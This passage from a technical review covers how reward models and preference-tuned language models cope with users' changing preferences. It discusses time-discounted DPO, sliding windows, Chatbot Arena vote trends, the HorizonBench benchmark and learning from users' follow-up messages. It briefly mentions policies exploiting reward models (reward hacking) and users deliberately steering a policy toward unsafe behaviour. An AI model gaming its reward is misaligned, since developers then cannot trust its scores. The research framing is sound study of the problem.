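Uncertainty estimates are especially important in GRPO because it treats every reward score in a group as equally reliable, so an unreliable high score can produce a large update. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of each score and uses it to reweight the advantages. The paper reports better-calibrated reward models and less exploitation of the reward model than standard GRPO on three preference datasets.

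The estimates come from conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of an interval so that a chosen share of held-out examples falls inside it. Standard conformal prediction guarantees this share only for new examples that resemble the held-out ones. Policy shift breaks that condition, so the intervals may be too narrow for the replies where they matter most.

The older ensemble results still support penalising disagreement to defend against errors that differ between models, and the 2026 theory helps explain why this works. But those results don't support Coste and colleagues' stronger claim that conservative scoring practically eliminates overoptimisation, because shared errors persisted with human labels. An uncertainty estimate learned from the same comparisons as the reward model is also unlikely to detect errors the model learned from them, even if the estimate is well calibrated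 and takes little compute.

### Caution slows adaptation

These safeguards can also prevent a reward model from learning a real change in preferences. Suppose the share of users who prefer the longer reply falls from 70% to 35%, and new labels make up 10% of the data. The pooled share is still 66.5%, so ten reward models trained on the data would all score longer replies higher. Label flipping would then reverse the new votes for short replies as if they were mistakes. Removing pairs of replies with very different lengths would discard the comparisons that show the change most clearly.

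Conservative scoring can cause a similar delay. If users now want 30-word replies but the old data contain hardly any, the reward models may give them conflicting scores. A disagreement penalty then steers the policy away from the replies users want. A strong KL penalty has the same effect, because the reference model rarely writes such short replies.

Relying heavily on a small batch of new labels has the opposite risk, that the reward model can learn patterns that arose by chance. Among 100 features that have nothing to do with people's preferences, such as which reply has more commas, about three will match people's choices in at least 40 of 64 comparisons by chance. An irrelevant feature has practically no chance of reaching the same rate, 62.5%, in 6,400 comparisons.

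Training repeatedly on a small dataset doesn't replace collecting new labels. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training for four passes instead of one didn't change the gold score, while four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Updating an existing reward model probably takes fewer comparisons than training a new one, since the model only has to learn what has changed.

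A running average is a simple example of the trade-off. Suppose the developer estimates the share of users who prefer the longer reply from batches of 64 labels, and each new batch gets a weight of 50%. After the drop from 70% to 35%, the estimate moves halfway to the new value in one batch, but its random error has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. With a weight of 5%, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point, but the estimate takes 14 batches to move halfway. Collecting 256 labels per batch would halve the random error at either weight, and the estimate would adjust in the same number of batches.

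## Preferences that drift across a whole user base

Label flipping and disagreement penalties can mistake a change of mind for an error because the standard Bradley-Terry model ignores when people gave their labels. The time-dependent Bradley-Terry model makes the reward a function of the time $t$ as well as the conversation and the reply:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,t)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t)-r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

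The 160-word reply can then score 0.85 higher than the 80-word one in January and 0.62 lower in June, with both sets of labels correct. A reward model that ignores time can learn only one difference for the pair, so it has to treat correct labels from one period or the other as noise.

Suppose 1,000 comparisons each pair a long reply with a short one. Users chose the long reply in the first 700, then changed their minds and chose the short reply in the last 300. Because 70% of the pooled votes favor long replies, the best-fitting reward difference between long and short replies is +0.85, and the reward model learns the outdated preference. It gets about 70% of held-out comparisons right if the developer draws them at random from the same pool, but it gets all current comparisons wrong. Testing on only the newest labels would reveal the problem.

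More labels in the same proportions wouldn't help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes a similar limit, where even unlimited labels from people who disagree lead only to an aggregate of their preferences.

### Weighting comparisons by age

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, first posted in 2024, give recent comparisons more weight. Every comparison needs a timestamp $t_i$, and the aim is to learn the reward at the present step $T$. For an explicit reward model, the loss is

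$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-1-t_i}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i})-r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

where $y_{c,i}$ and $y_{r,i}$ are the chosen and rejected replies, $r$ is the current reward and $\gamma$, the discount, lies between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, comparisons 20 steps older have a weight of 0.36, and all the weights in a long history add up to about 20 steps of data. With $\gamma=1$, the loss is the ordinary one.

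Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), replaces the reward with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as DPO does, and trains the policy directly. If $h_i$ is the resulting difference in reward between the chosen and rejected replies, the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-1-t_i}\,\sigma(-h_i)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_{c,i}\mid x_i)-\nabla\log\pi(y_{r,i}\mid x_i)\big)$$

The factor $\sigma(-h_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice. If that probability is 73%, a new label has a strength of 0.73 and a label 20 steps older has a strength of 0.26. The old label still pushes the policy towards the old preference, but less strongly.

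Discounting therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward model will predict the new preference. If the 1,000 comparisons arrived over ten equal steps, a discount of 0.95 still gives a 64% predicted preference for long replies. A discount of 0.8 lowers this to 45%, and 0.5 to 12%.

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the policy's regret, the reward it loses under current preferences compared with the best policy. The proof covers policies that are linear in $d$ fixed features. It lets preferences change in any way, gradually or all at once, as long as the distances the true parameters move from step to step add up to at most $B$. With $n$ comparisons spread over $T$ steps and a discount of $1-\sqrt{B/(dT)}$, the regret is at most of order

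$$d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For a fixed total drift, halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods with constant preferences need only four times as many.

The bound is useful only if preference drift slows down or stops. The theory assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons per step, so $n$ grows only as time passes. If preferences keep drifting at a steady speed, the limit on total drift, $B$, grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound gets larger instead of smaller. The developer also has to know $B$ in advance to set the discount.

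### Stale labels or too few labels

A discount of 0.95 responds to a sudden change as slowly as the previous section's running average with a weight of 5%. When preferences drift gradually, the estimate lags behind them by a steady amount. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of a discounted estimate of the share of users who prefer the longer reply. This error combines the lag with random error, assuming 100 labels per step and a share near 50%.

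| Discount | No drift | Share falls 0.1 points per step | Share falls 1 point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 19.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Without drift, the error comes entirely from having too few labels, so the heaviest discounting does worst. When the share falls by 1 point per step, stale labels cause nearly all of the error at a discount factor of 0.95. The best discount factor depends on how fast preferences drift, which the developer usually doesn't know.

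A sliding window instead gives the latest $w$ steps full weight and drops everything older. A window of 39 steps has the same random error as a discount of 0.95, and the same lag under steady drift. But ten steps after a sudden change, labels from before the change make up 74% of the window and only 60% of the discounted weight. After 39 steps, the window contains none of them, while they still make up 14% of the discounted weight.

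Windows may have another advantage over discounts when the network is large, because they exclude old comparisons from training entirely. A discount is a kind of importance weight, so its effect may fade with long training, as in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Over 100 steps, a discount of 0.95 produces weights that differ by up to 160 to 1, which is within the range they tested. A network that can fit the old and new comparisons separately may learn both, despite the discount.

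A third option is to restart and discard all earlier data, either on a schedule or when a test detects a change. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) compares all three in bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and observes only that action's reward. For linear rewards, the three have regret bounds of the same order, and the basic version of each requires the total drift as an input. Weights often work better in practice when drift is gradual. One algorithm restarts whenever a detector finds too much change, and achieves the best possible order of regret without that input. But its guarantee requires the same set of actions at every step, and a chatbot's possible replies change with every prompt.

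### Experiments with constructed drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on drift that they constructed themselves. None of their experiments follows real users whose preferences changed.

The simplest experiment has eight parameters and 100 steps of 20 comparisons each. The true preferences stay constant for 33 steps, rotate gradually for the next 33, and stay constant again. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of new pairs correctly with any discount from 0.5 to 0.97, including the theoretical value of about 0.94. Ordinary DPO did clearly worse. Sliding windows of 10 and 33 steps eventually did about as well as NS-DPO but needed more training, and longer windows did worse because they included conflicting labels.

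The other experiments fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. One used survey questions on global issues and gradually shifted the answers from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. This drift is mathematically the same as gradually replacing American annotators with annotators from another country. Discounting older labels can also track a change in the mix of users, but a developer who had recorded each annotator's country could have kept using every label.

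Another experiment simulated a sudden change in preferences on UltraFeedback. The reward model PairRM labelled the comparisons before the change, and another, ArmoRM, labelled those after it. The training set had 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 steps, with the change at step 51, 66 or 81. Son and colleagues also varied the share of training pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 50% throughout, while DPO fell behind by up to about 20 points when the change came late and nearly all preferences reversed. When the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, NS-DPO only matched DPO. With the change at step 81, old labels had 80% of the weight in DPO but only about 35% in NS-DPO, which used a discount of 0.95.

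Another test switched from labels based on helpfulness to labels based on safety. NS-DPO's lead over DPO was larger when the change was more recent, and it exceeded 10 points when the drift was gradual. But in the sudden-change version, Son and colleagues used the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't normally know, to calculate a discount that gave earlier labels weights below 1%.

They also ran a control on UltraFeedback without drift, in which NS-DPO matched DPO. They conclude that discounting does no harm when preferences are constant. Whether it does harm probably depends on the amount of data. With a discount of 0.95, the 10,000 comparisons have the same random error as about 3,900 equally weighted ones, which may have been enough for this task. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons would be equivalent to about 390, far below the 2,000 or so that Gao and colleagues' reward models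 needed to do much better than chance.

All these language-model experiments measure how often the trained policy's implicit reward ranks a test pair correctly. They don't test the quality of the policy's replies, or the equivalent loss for a separate reward model.

### Drift measured in public votes

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts, provides dated votes from real users. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs in which both models were fixed versions, so any change in how people voted on a pair had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

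Besides choosing an answer or declaring a tie, voters could say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Across 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. The trend remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, topic and difficulty of prompts, and for changes to the website.

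A change in who votes doesn't explain the rise either. Among voters active for at least a month, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. (The log identifies voters by network address, so "the same voter" may sometimes be several people.) Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. With each later month of joining, a newcomer's first vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad".

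Choices between the two answers were much more stable. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over that year's 7.4 months of data, the 95% interval for the total change in this share was −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points.

Both can be true under the Bradley-Terry model. A voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below some standard of quality. If that standard rises, both answers fall short by the same additional amount, and the difference between their rewards stays the same. Rising standards therefore have little effect on pairwise comparisons, but they do change labels that mark a single reply as acceptable or unacceptable. Users in 2024 were more likely to reject a reply that users had accepted in 2023.

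Developers who use such labels could correct them instead of discounting them, because the drift was nearly the same for all models. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's effect from other pairs of fixed models and subtracted it, which cut the average trend for 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could keep some fixed replies in the labelling queue and use them to correct old labels.

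The stable choices in 2024 are weaker evidence that style preferences stayed the same. If voters came to prefer shorter answers, the stronger model could win more often in some pairs and less often in others, leaving its overall share unchanged. The log includes answer lengths, but Chen and colleagues use them only as a control and to check that the models hadn't changed. The stronger model's share also fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months of the data, when there were few votes. The analysis covers only the period up to August 2024.

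*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) pools two public releases of Arena votes, covering June to August 2024 and April to July 2025, to estimate which kinds of response people prefer. Fitting the same model to each period separately would directly test whether those preferences drifted.

Another difficulty is that people sometimes answer the same question differently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six questions appeared twice in every session. People changed their answer to the same question 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

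Much of the apparent drift may be inconsistency. If people change their answers at random and equal numbers switch in each direction, the overall share choosing each answer stays the same, and discounting old labels only throws away data. Keswani and colleagues recommend reweighting for genuine changes of mind and noise-resistant training for random ones. They also suggest asking people for their reasons, because the choices alone often don't reveal which kind of change has occurred.

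### When to keep old comparisons

Discounting worked for Son and colleagues, who changed the preferences but used a fixed set of replies. Wolf and colleagues found that keeping every comparison worked best, but they changed the policy and kept the preferences fixed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Whether to train on old preference pairs depends mainly on whether people would still judge them the same way. If they wouldn't, the old pairs help only if the benefit of more data outweighs the bias they add towards outdated judgements.

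A rough calculation shows how much drift is tolerable. Suppose the developer has 700 old and 300 new labels on one question, and opinion is close to evenly divided. The new labels alone give a random error of 2.9 percentage points. Pooling all 1,000 lowers this to 1.6 points but adds a systematic error of 0.7 times the change in opinion. Pooling is better only if opinion has moved by less than about 3.5 points. With ten times as many labels from each period, the threshold falls to 1.1 points, because the new labels alone then have less random error.

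By this measure, old pairwise comparisons are worth keeping given the 2024 Arena results, but clearly worth dropping after a fall from 70% to 35%. A reward model also has to learn far more than one share from its data, so it can tolerate more drift than this calculation suggests. It is hard to know which case applies, because telling a 3.5-point change from chance takes well over 1,000 labels at each date.

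Neither experiment shows what to do when the policy and preferences change together, as they probably do in a deployed product. In that case, the oldest comparisons cover the earliest policies' replies, so giving them less weight also reduces the evidence about kinds of reply that the current policy rarely writes. That evidence may matter if a later policy produces such replies again. Having people relabel a sample of old pairs would separate the two problems, because it updates the judgements but keeps the old replies.

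In continual alignment, where a model is updated repeatedly as its goals change, developers also have to decide how far new data should override old. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) argues that the main problem with changing goals is conflict between old and new preferences, not just forgetting. *LifeAlign* (2025) emphasises retention, consolidating earlier preferences into a long-term memory while adapting to new ones. That helps when the earlier preferences are still valid, but it could also preserve outdated ones.

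### When only some preferences change, or old ones return

Users may come to want shorter replies while caring just as much about accuracy. Applying the same discount to all older labels then reduces the weight of good labels as well as stale ones. Suppose 100 labels per step are spread evenly over 20 topics, and preferences change on only one topic. After 100 steps, each topic has 500 labels and a random error of about 2.2 points. A discount of 0.95 per step raises this error to about 3.6 points on the 19 topics where preferences didn't change.

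Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, try to forget only what has become wrong. Their system is a small network that predicts how a user will rate each of several language models' replies and then chooses one to show. A matrix $A^{-1}$ records how uncertain the network is about each combination of features. Each rating reduces the uncertainty for replies with similar features. If the prediction was further off than usual for that user, PEARL adds some uncertainty back:

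$$A^{-1}\leftarrow A^{-1}+\eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\,g\,g^{\top}$$

Here $g$ is the vector of features for that user and reply, $r$ is the actual rating, $\hat r$ is the predicted rating and $\eta$ controls the size of the correction. The system then tries replies with those features more often, while its uncertainty about everything else stays low. It also regularly retrains the network on recent ratings.

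Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people of replies from 21 language models. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that used sliding windows or discounts. When preferences were constant, it did about as well as simply choosing the highest predicted rating. But this drift was also artificial, because they reversed all the ratings of some users and left the other users' ratings alone. The experiment therefore shows that selective forgetting helps when some users change completely. It doesn't test their motivating example, a user who changes one preference and keeps the rest.

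A simpler approach for a reward model trained on comparisons is to set a separate discount for each topic or quality. The developer would need enough recent labels in each category to see whether preferences there have changed, so 20 categories would need about 20 times as many labels as one.

Discounting also works badly when earlier preferences return. Suppose students want long explanations during term and short answers in the holidays. With a discount of 0.95 per week, labels from the same week a year ago have a weight of only 0.07. The reward model has to relearn the term-time preference every year, and it lags behind students' preferences while it does. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) reports that discounted regression performed steadily under both gradual and periodic drift in a synthetic test, but the test varied the context of each decision, not people's preferences.

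If the developer knows what causes the cycle, the reward model can take it as an input, just as it can take the channel for voice users. The model can then learn a separate preference for term time, and the developer can keep every year's labels at full weight. Son and colleagues tried something similar by adding the time step to each prompt, and it barely improved on ordinary DPO. But they tested the model on a time step that wasn't in the training data, so it had to extrapolate. It wouldn't have to do that for school terms, because they recur and the old labels already cover them.

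## Individual users whose preferences change

Discounts and sliding windows can work for a whole user base because many people keep supplying new labels, but a single user supplies very few. Suppose someone has chosen the longer of two replies 70% of the time and now chooses the shorter one three times in a row. The chance of this is 2.7% if the preference hasn't changed, and 27% if the user now chooses the longer reply only 35% of the time. If one user in 20 has changed in this way, the probability that this user has is only about 35%.

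An average can also hide individual changes. If 10% of users switch from preferring long replies to short ones and another 10% switch the other way, the share of users who prefer each length stays the same, and a reward model for the average needs no update. But a system that stores each user's preference is now wrong about 20% of users.

Some changes in preference don't last. Someone who wants a two-line answer while boarding a train may want a full explanation that evening. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls separating stable signals from passing noise the key challenge in tracking a user's preferences. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of what people express is lasting. They took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's posts drawn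 from different forums, and had GPT-4o score every post on 26 psychological scales. They found that stable differences between people accounted for only about 27% of the variance, and they attribute the other 73% to context.

That 73% also includes measurement error, which may be large. Harry and colleagues extracted features from each post in two ways, and the two sets of scores for the same scale had an average correlation of only 0.06. They argue that noise can't explain the result because the share was almost the same on all 26 scales, but equally noisy scales would also have similar shares. The scales also cover personality, values and attitudes to risk, not preferences between replies.

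### A benchmark with outdated preferences

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) define the task of tracking one user's preferences as they change. The hidden state $u_t$ lists the user's current preferences and stays constant until a life event changes some of them. The true reward for reply $y$ in context $x$ is $R(x,y;u_t)$. A model never observes $u_t$, so it has to compute a score $s(y\mid H_t,x)$ from the conversation history $H_t$. If the score relies on a preference the user no longer holds, the model ranks replies by an outdated reward.

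Real conversations don't record when or why a preference changed, so Li and colleagues first generate a sequence of preferences and then have language models write six months of conversations that fit it. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences. A short conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences, but later conversations may reveal them.

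In one example, a restaurant owner asks for support after a breakup and likes replies that tell stories. After several life events, including a fire at the restaurant, the owner comes to prefer step-by-step plans. The owner later asks for "a confidence jolt" before a radio debate. The model must choose among five replies, including a story, a three-step plan and a series of reflective questions. The correct choice is the plan, while the story matches the old preference.

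The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, with an average history of about 163,000 tokens. Li and colleagues started with 45,006 questions and kept only those that five language models all got wrong without the history. This filter removes questions whose answer is obvious from the replies alone, but it also leaves a higher proportion of questions whose correct reply looks unappealing without the history. A model can therefore score below the 20% expected from random guessing, and the absolute scores are hard to interpret. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 25 models in the main test.

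| Model | Changed preferences | Unchanged preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.6 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.9 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| o3 | 14.9 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5 | 12.2 | 15.4 |
| Average of all 25 | 25.1 | 27.9 |

In this test, all 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by only 2.7 points on average. Most errors had nothing to do with change, since the models also got 72% of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong. When a model was wrong about a changed preference, it chose the outdated one 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. That is a weak effect, about 3 extra outdated answers per 100 questions.

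How long ago a preference was mentioned doesn't explain the errors. When Li and colleagues used shorter histories and tested preferences within two weeks of their last mention, the gap widened to 5.7 points. Repeating the new preference didn't reliably help either. In histories generated by two of the three language models, accuracy was lower when the new preference came up more often than the old one.

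Another test shows more directly that models have trouble inferring the change. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and gave two newer models only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra answered 27.0% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, slightly less than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user states the new preference raised these figures to 49.0% and 69.0%, so even when told the preference, the models often failed to pick the reply that fit it.

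Some of the benchmark's answers are also debatable. Three people read the life-event conversations for 60 questions and chose which of five preferences the user would now have. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 86.7% of questions, and all three agreed with it on 70%. The 25 models' accuracy was only 29.9% on the questions where all three agreed with it, so doubtful answers don't explain the low scores.

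### How often life events change what people want

Li and colleagues based the 15% chance on a study of real people. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants repeatedly named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 experiences with complete ratings, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least 3 points on a seven-point scale.

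The figure depends heavily on what counts as a change. It rises to 45.7% with a threshold of 2 points and falls to 6.6% with a threshold of 4. The estimate also leaves out cancelled and delayed events, which could have shown how often ratings move this much when no event occurs. Keswani and colleagues' results from repeating questions suggest that some of the movement is inconsistency. The participants weren't typical users, since 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

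### Memory systems keep the wrong things

A developer might store notes about each user, or search old conversations for relevant passages, instead of giving the model the whole history. Li and colleagues found that search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%, depending on the method. A keyword search found the life-event conversation for 18.5% of questions, less than the 22.1% expected from picking passages at random. A conversation about a restaurant fire shares few words with a request for encouragement, so a keyword search is unlikely to return it.

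Having the models take notes didn't help either, even when they were told to record any preference that had changed. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 27.0% with the relevant conversations to 21.5% with its own notes on them, and Gemini 4 Argon's fell from 58.0% to 42.0%.

A memory that keeps only a user's latest preference loses the reason for the change, and with it any sign that the old preference might return. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes intense hikes, avoids hiking after an injury, and then takes light walks after recovering. The paper's method, EvoMem, logs each change, the reason for it and the evidence. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across tests of changing software, computer tasks and user preferences.

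### Inferring the reward from recent choices

A reward model can also infer a user's preferences from a few examples in its input, with no retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a simplified transformer that does this. For each of $M$ past comparisons, the input contains the difference $\phi_j$ between the two replies' features and the user's choice $z_j$, which is +1 for the first reply and −1 for the second. For a new pair with feature difference $\phi_q$, the predicted chance that the user prefers the first reply is

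$$\sigma\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}z_j\,\phi_j^{\top}U\phi_q\Big)$$

where training learns the matrix $U$ from many users and then fixes it.

Sun and colleagues assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta$, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Feature differences must be bounded and have the same distribution for everyone, and the training users must vary enough to determine $U$. Training then has a single best solution, so poor optimisation can't explain any failure. They prove that the predicted probabilities can still be wrong for some users, however many choices the model is given.

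Their proof uses a single feature whose difference is always +1 or −1. The average of $z\phi$ is $\tanh(\theta/2)$, which is 0.46 for a user with $\theta=1$ and 0.91 for one with $\theta=3$. The correct multiplier is 2.16 for the first user and 3.31 for the second, but $U$ is one fixed number. If $U$ is set to 2.16, the model predicts that the second user will choose the better reply 88% of the time, but the true figure is 95%.

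Sun and colleagues prove a limit of a fixed linear step, but they conclude that adapting to new users from binary choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers. The proof doesn't support this conclusion, because the choices in the example determine $\theta$ exactly, and a model that could invert the tanh function would recover it. The predicted winner is also right for both users, and only the probability is wrong.

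Their remedy is to add the time that each choice takes. They assume that evidence for one reply builds up at a rate equal to the reward difference $\Delta$, plus random noise, until it reaches a fixed threshold. People then decide faster when they have stronger preferences, and

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

where $t$ is the response time. For the two users above, the average times are 0.231 and 0.151, and the formula returns 1 and 3. The ratio is linear in the reward, so a fixed $U$ now works for everyone.

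Estimating these averages requires repeated answers to the same comparison. In the theorem, these answers come from $K$ people with identical rewards, and the error bound shrinks only as both $K$ and the number of examples grow. The result therefore applies to a group of like-minded people, while one user answering each comparison once would provide only $K=1$. In a chat product, response time would also depend on how long the replies take to read, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

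The idea was tested by predicting users' choices. The table gives the accuracy in percent for simulated users from the training population and for users with different kinds of preference.

| Input | Simple transformer, familiar users | Simple transformer, new kind | GPT-2, familiar users | GPT-2, new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 93.6 | 78.3 | 92.5 | 69.4 |
| Choices and response times | 87.8 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 87.5 |

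Adding response times greatly improved accuracy on new kinds of users but slightly reduced it on familiar ones. In a second test, 42 real people chose between pairs of snacks. With 16 example choices, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on people left out of training from 63.1% to 70.5%. With 4 examples, accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 60.5%.

Neither test included users whose preferences changed. The simple transformer averages its examples without regard to order, so if 12 of 16 choices predate a change of mind, the old preference still outweighs the new one. The developer could supply only the latest 4, but in the snack test, going from 16 examples to 4 lowered accuracy by 10 points. Time-discounted training involves the same trade-off between stale labels and too few labels.

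### Learning from what the user writes next

Users often react to a reply in their next message, which can specify what was wrong with it in a way that a click or reaction can't. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn these messages into a training signal without a reward model. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has four steps:

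1. The policy writes a reply $y$ to conversation $x$, and the user answers with a message $o$.
2. The same policy reads the conversation again, this time with $o$ added as a hint about the future.
3. For each token $y_i$ of the original reply, the method compares the token's probability with and without the hint.
4. The policy update makes tokens more likely if the hint raised their probability and less likely if the hint lowered it.

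The advantage of each token is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the word "water" from 60% to 6%, that word's advantage is −2.3. An unrelated next message has little effect on the probabilities, so the policy barely changes.

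Kleine Buening and colleagues also relate the advantage to the user's hidden reward. They make the idealised assumptions that users choose messages according to their reward and that the policy treats those messages as a perfect Bayesian reasoner would. Under these assumptions, the average advantage of a whole reply equals its reward minus a normalising term. Because that term also depends on the reply, the reply with the highest advantage may not have the highest reward.

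In the main test of personalisation, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy summarised Reddit posts for a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. Its summaries beat those of the original policy more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. A version that simply had the user's profile in its prompt did about as well or slightly worse.

Two further tests changed the preferences during training:

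- After 250 interactions, the user switched to the opposite style, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The policy soon reversed what it had learned.
- An 8-billion-parameter policy met three preferences in turn, for 500 interactions each. They covered emojis, filler praise, and direct answers with little formatting. The policy kept the earlier preferences while learning the later ones, but none of the three conflicted.

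Neither test covers a user who reverses one preference and keeps the others.

All these users were simulated by language models, either an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model or Claude Haiku 4.5, which also judged the results. The model was told to comment briefly on whether each reply fitted the profile, and on nothing else. Real users comment far less often. A separate experiment trained on data from WildFeedback, which keeps the roughly 3% of conversations in a public chat log that contain signs of feedback. If each of those conversations had one useful message, a typical user would need about 1,700 conversations to supply 50 useful messages.

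That separate experiment did use real people's messages, from 14,000 conversations, and it raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.3% to 51.9%. But it pooled messages from many users, so the result is evidence about general quality, not about following one user's preferences.

SDPO also cannot distinguish a lasting preference from a passing one. If the person boarding the train writes "shorter, please", the update makes later replies shorter too, until further complaints undo it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer the policy towards unsafe behaviour in the same way.

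### Whether the reward model still needs updates

Inferring preferences at the time of use can make some updates unnecessary. The reward model in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes two scores for each reply in the same way for every user, then combines them with weights specific to the user. Training chooses starting weights from which one gradient step on a few comparisons gives a good fit for a new user. If a user's preferences changed, the developer could repeat that step on recent comparisons with little computation.

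But the two scoring functions are the same for everyone. If neither function's score depends on whether a reply is suitable for reading aloud, no choice of weights can express that preference, and the developer has to retrain the functions. Cai and colleagues say they assume preferences stay constant, and they didn't train a policy. Even for constant preferences, the benefit was small. With the same underlying features, accuracy on new users in PRISM was 64.9%, compared with 64.2% for one reward model shared by everyone. It was only 37.9% for the worst-served tenth of users.

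In the PEARL experiments, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy found that models without online updates did worse than random selection after moderate drift. PEARL updates after every interaction, giving a user's latest prediction error 70% of the weight in its running average. This lets it react after a single interaction, but it reacts the same way to one rating given in a bad mood as to a real change of mind. *PREFER* (2026), which personalises summaries of reviews, also updates online, but its estimates still lagged behind a simulated user's changing preferences because feedback arrives only after each interaction.

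I think inferring preferences at the time of use mostly replaces one source of error with another. A fixed reward model is wrong because its parameters describe an old preference. A model that uses the user's history can be wrong because it misses the change, relies on too few examples or treats a mood as a preference. It also relies on what it learned from earlier users about what a new job or an injury usually implies about the replies people want, and that can go out of date too. More context doesn't guarantee a more accurate score either. Harry and colleagues gave several reward models the same reply with different user profiles, and one model most favoured the profile that another most penalised.

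Asking the user avoids much of this inference. In HorizonBench, one sentence stating the new preference helped more than any search or memory method that Li and colleagues tried. But if only 17.5% of life events change what people want, an assistant that asked after every event would ask unnecessarily about five times out of six.

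## Evidence from deployed chat systems

Simulated users can show how a method responds to a known change, but not which changes occur in a real product. A few companies have published what happened when they retrained deployed assistants. Nie and colleagues give the most detailed account, covering 15 versions of the models behind Meta's AI characters. Meta developed the first seven before opening the product to the public in July 2024, and released the other eight by spring 2025.

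For each version, the team samples recent conversations, asks trained annotators to compare replies, and retrains the reward models on all the comparisons collected so far. It then trains a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and online reinforcement learning. A week-long A/B test compares the new policy with the model already in use, typically on a random 10% of traffic each.

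These tests measure engagement, not whether users think the replies are good. Engagement breadth is the average share of the week's periods in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Depth can therefore fall because a new version attracts more occasional users, even if nobody uses it less.

### Reward models tested on later conversations

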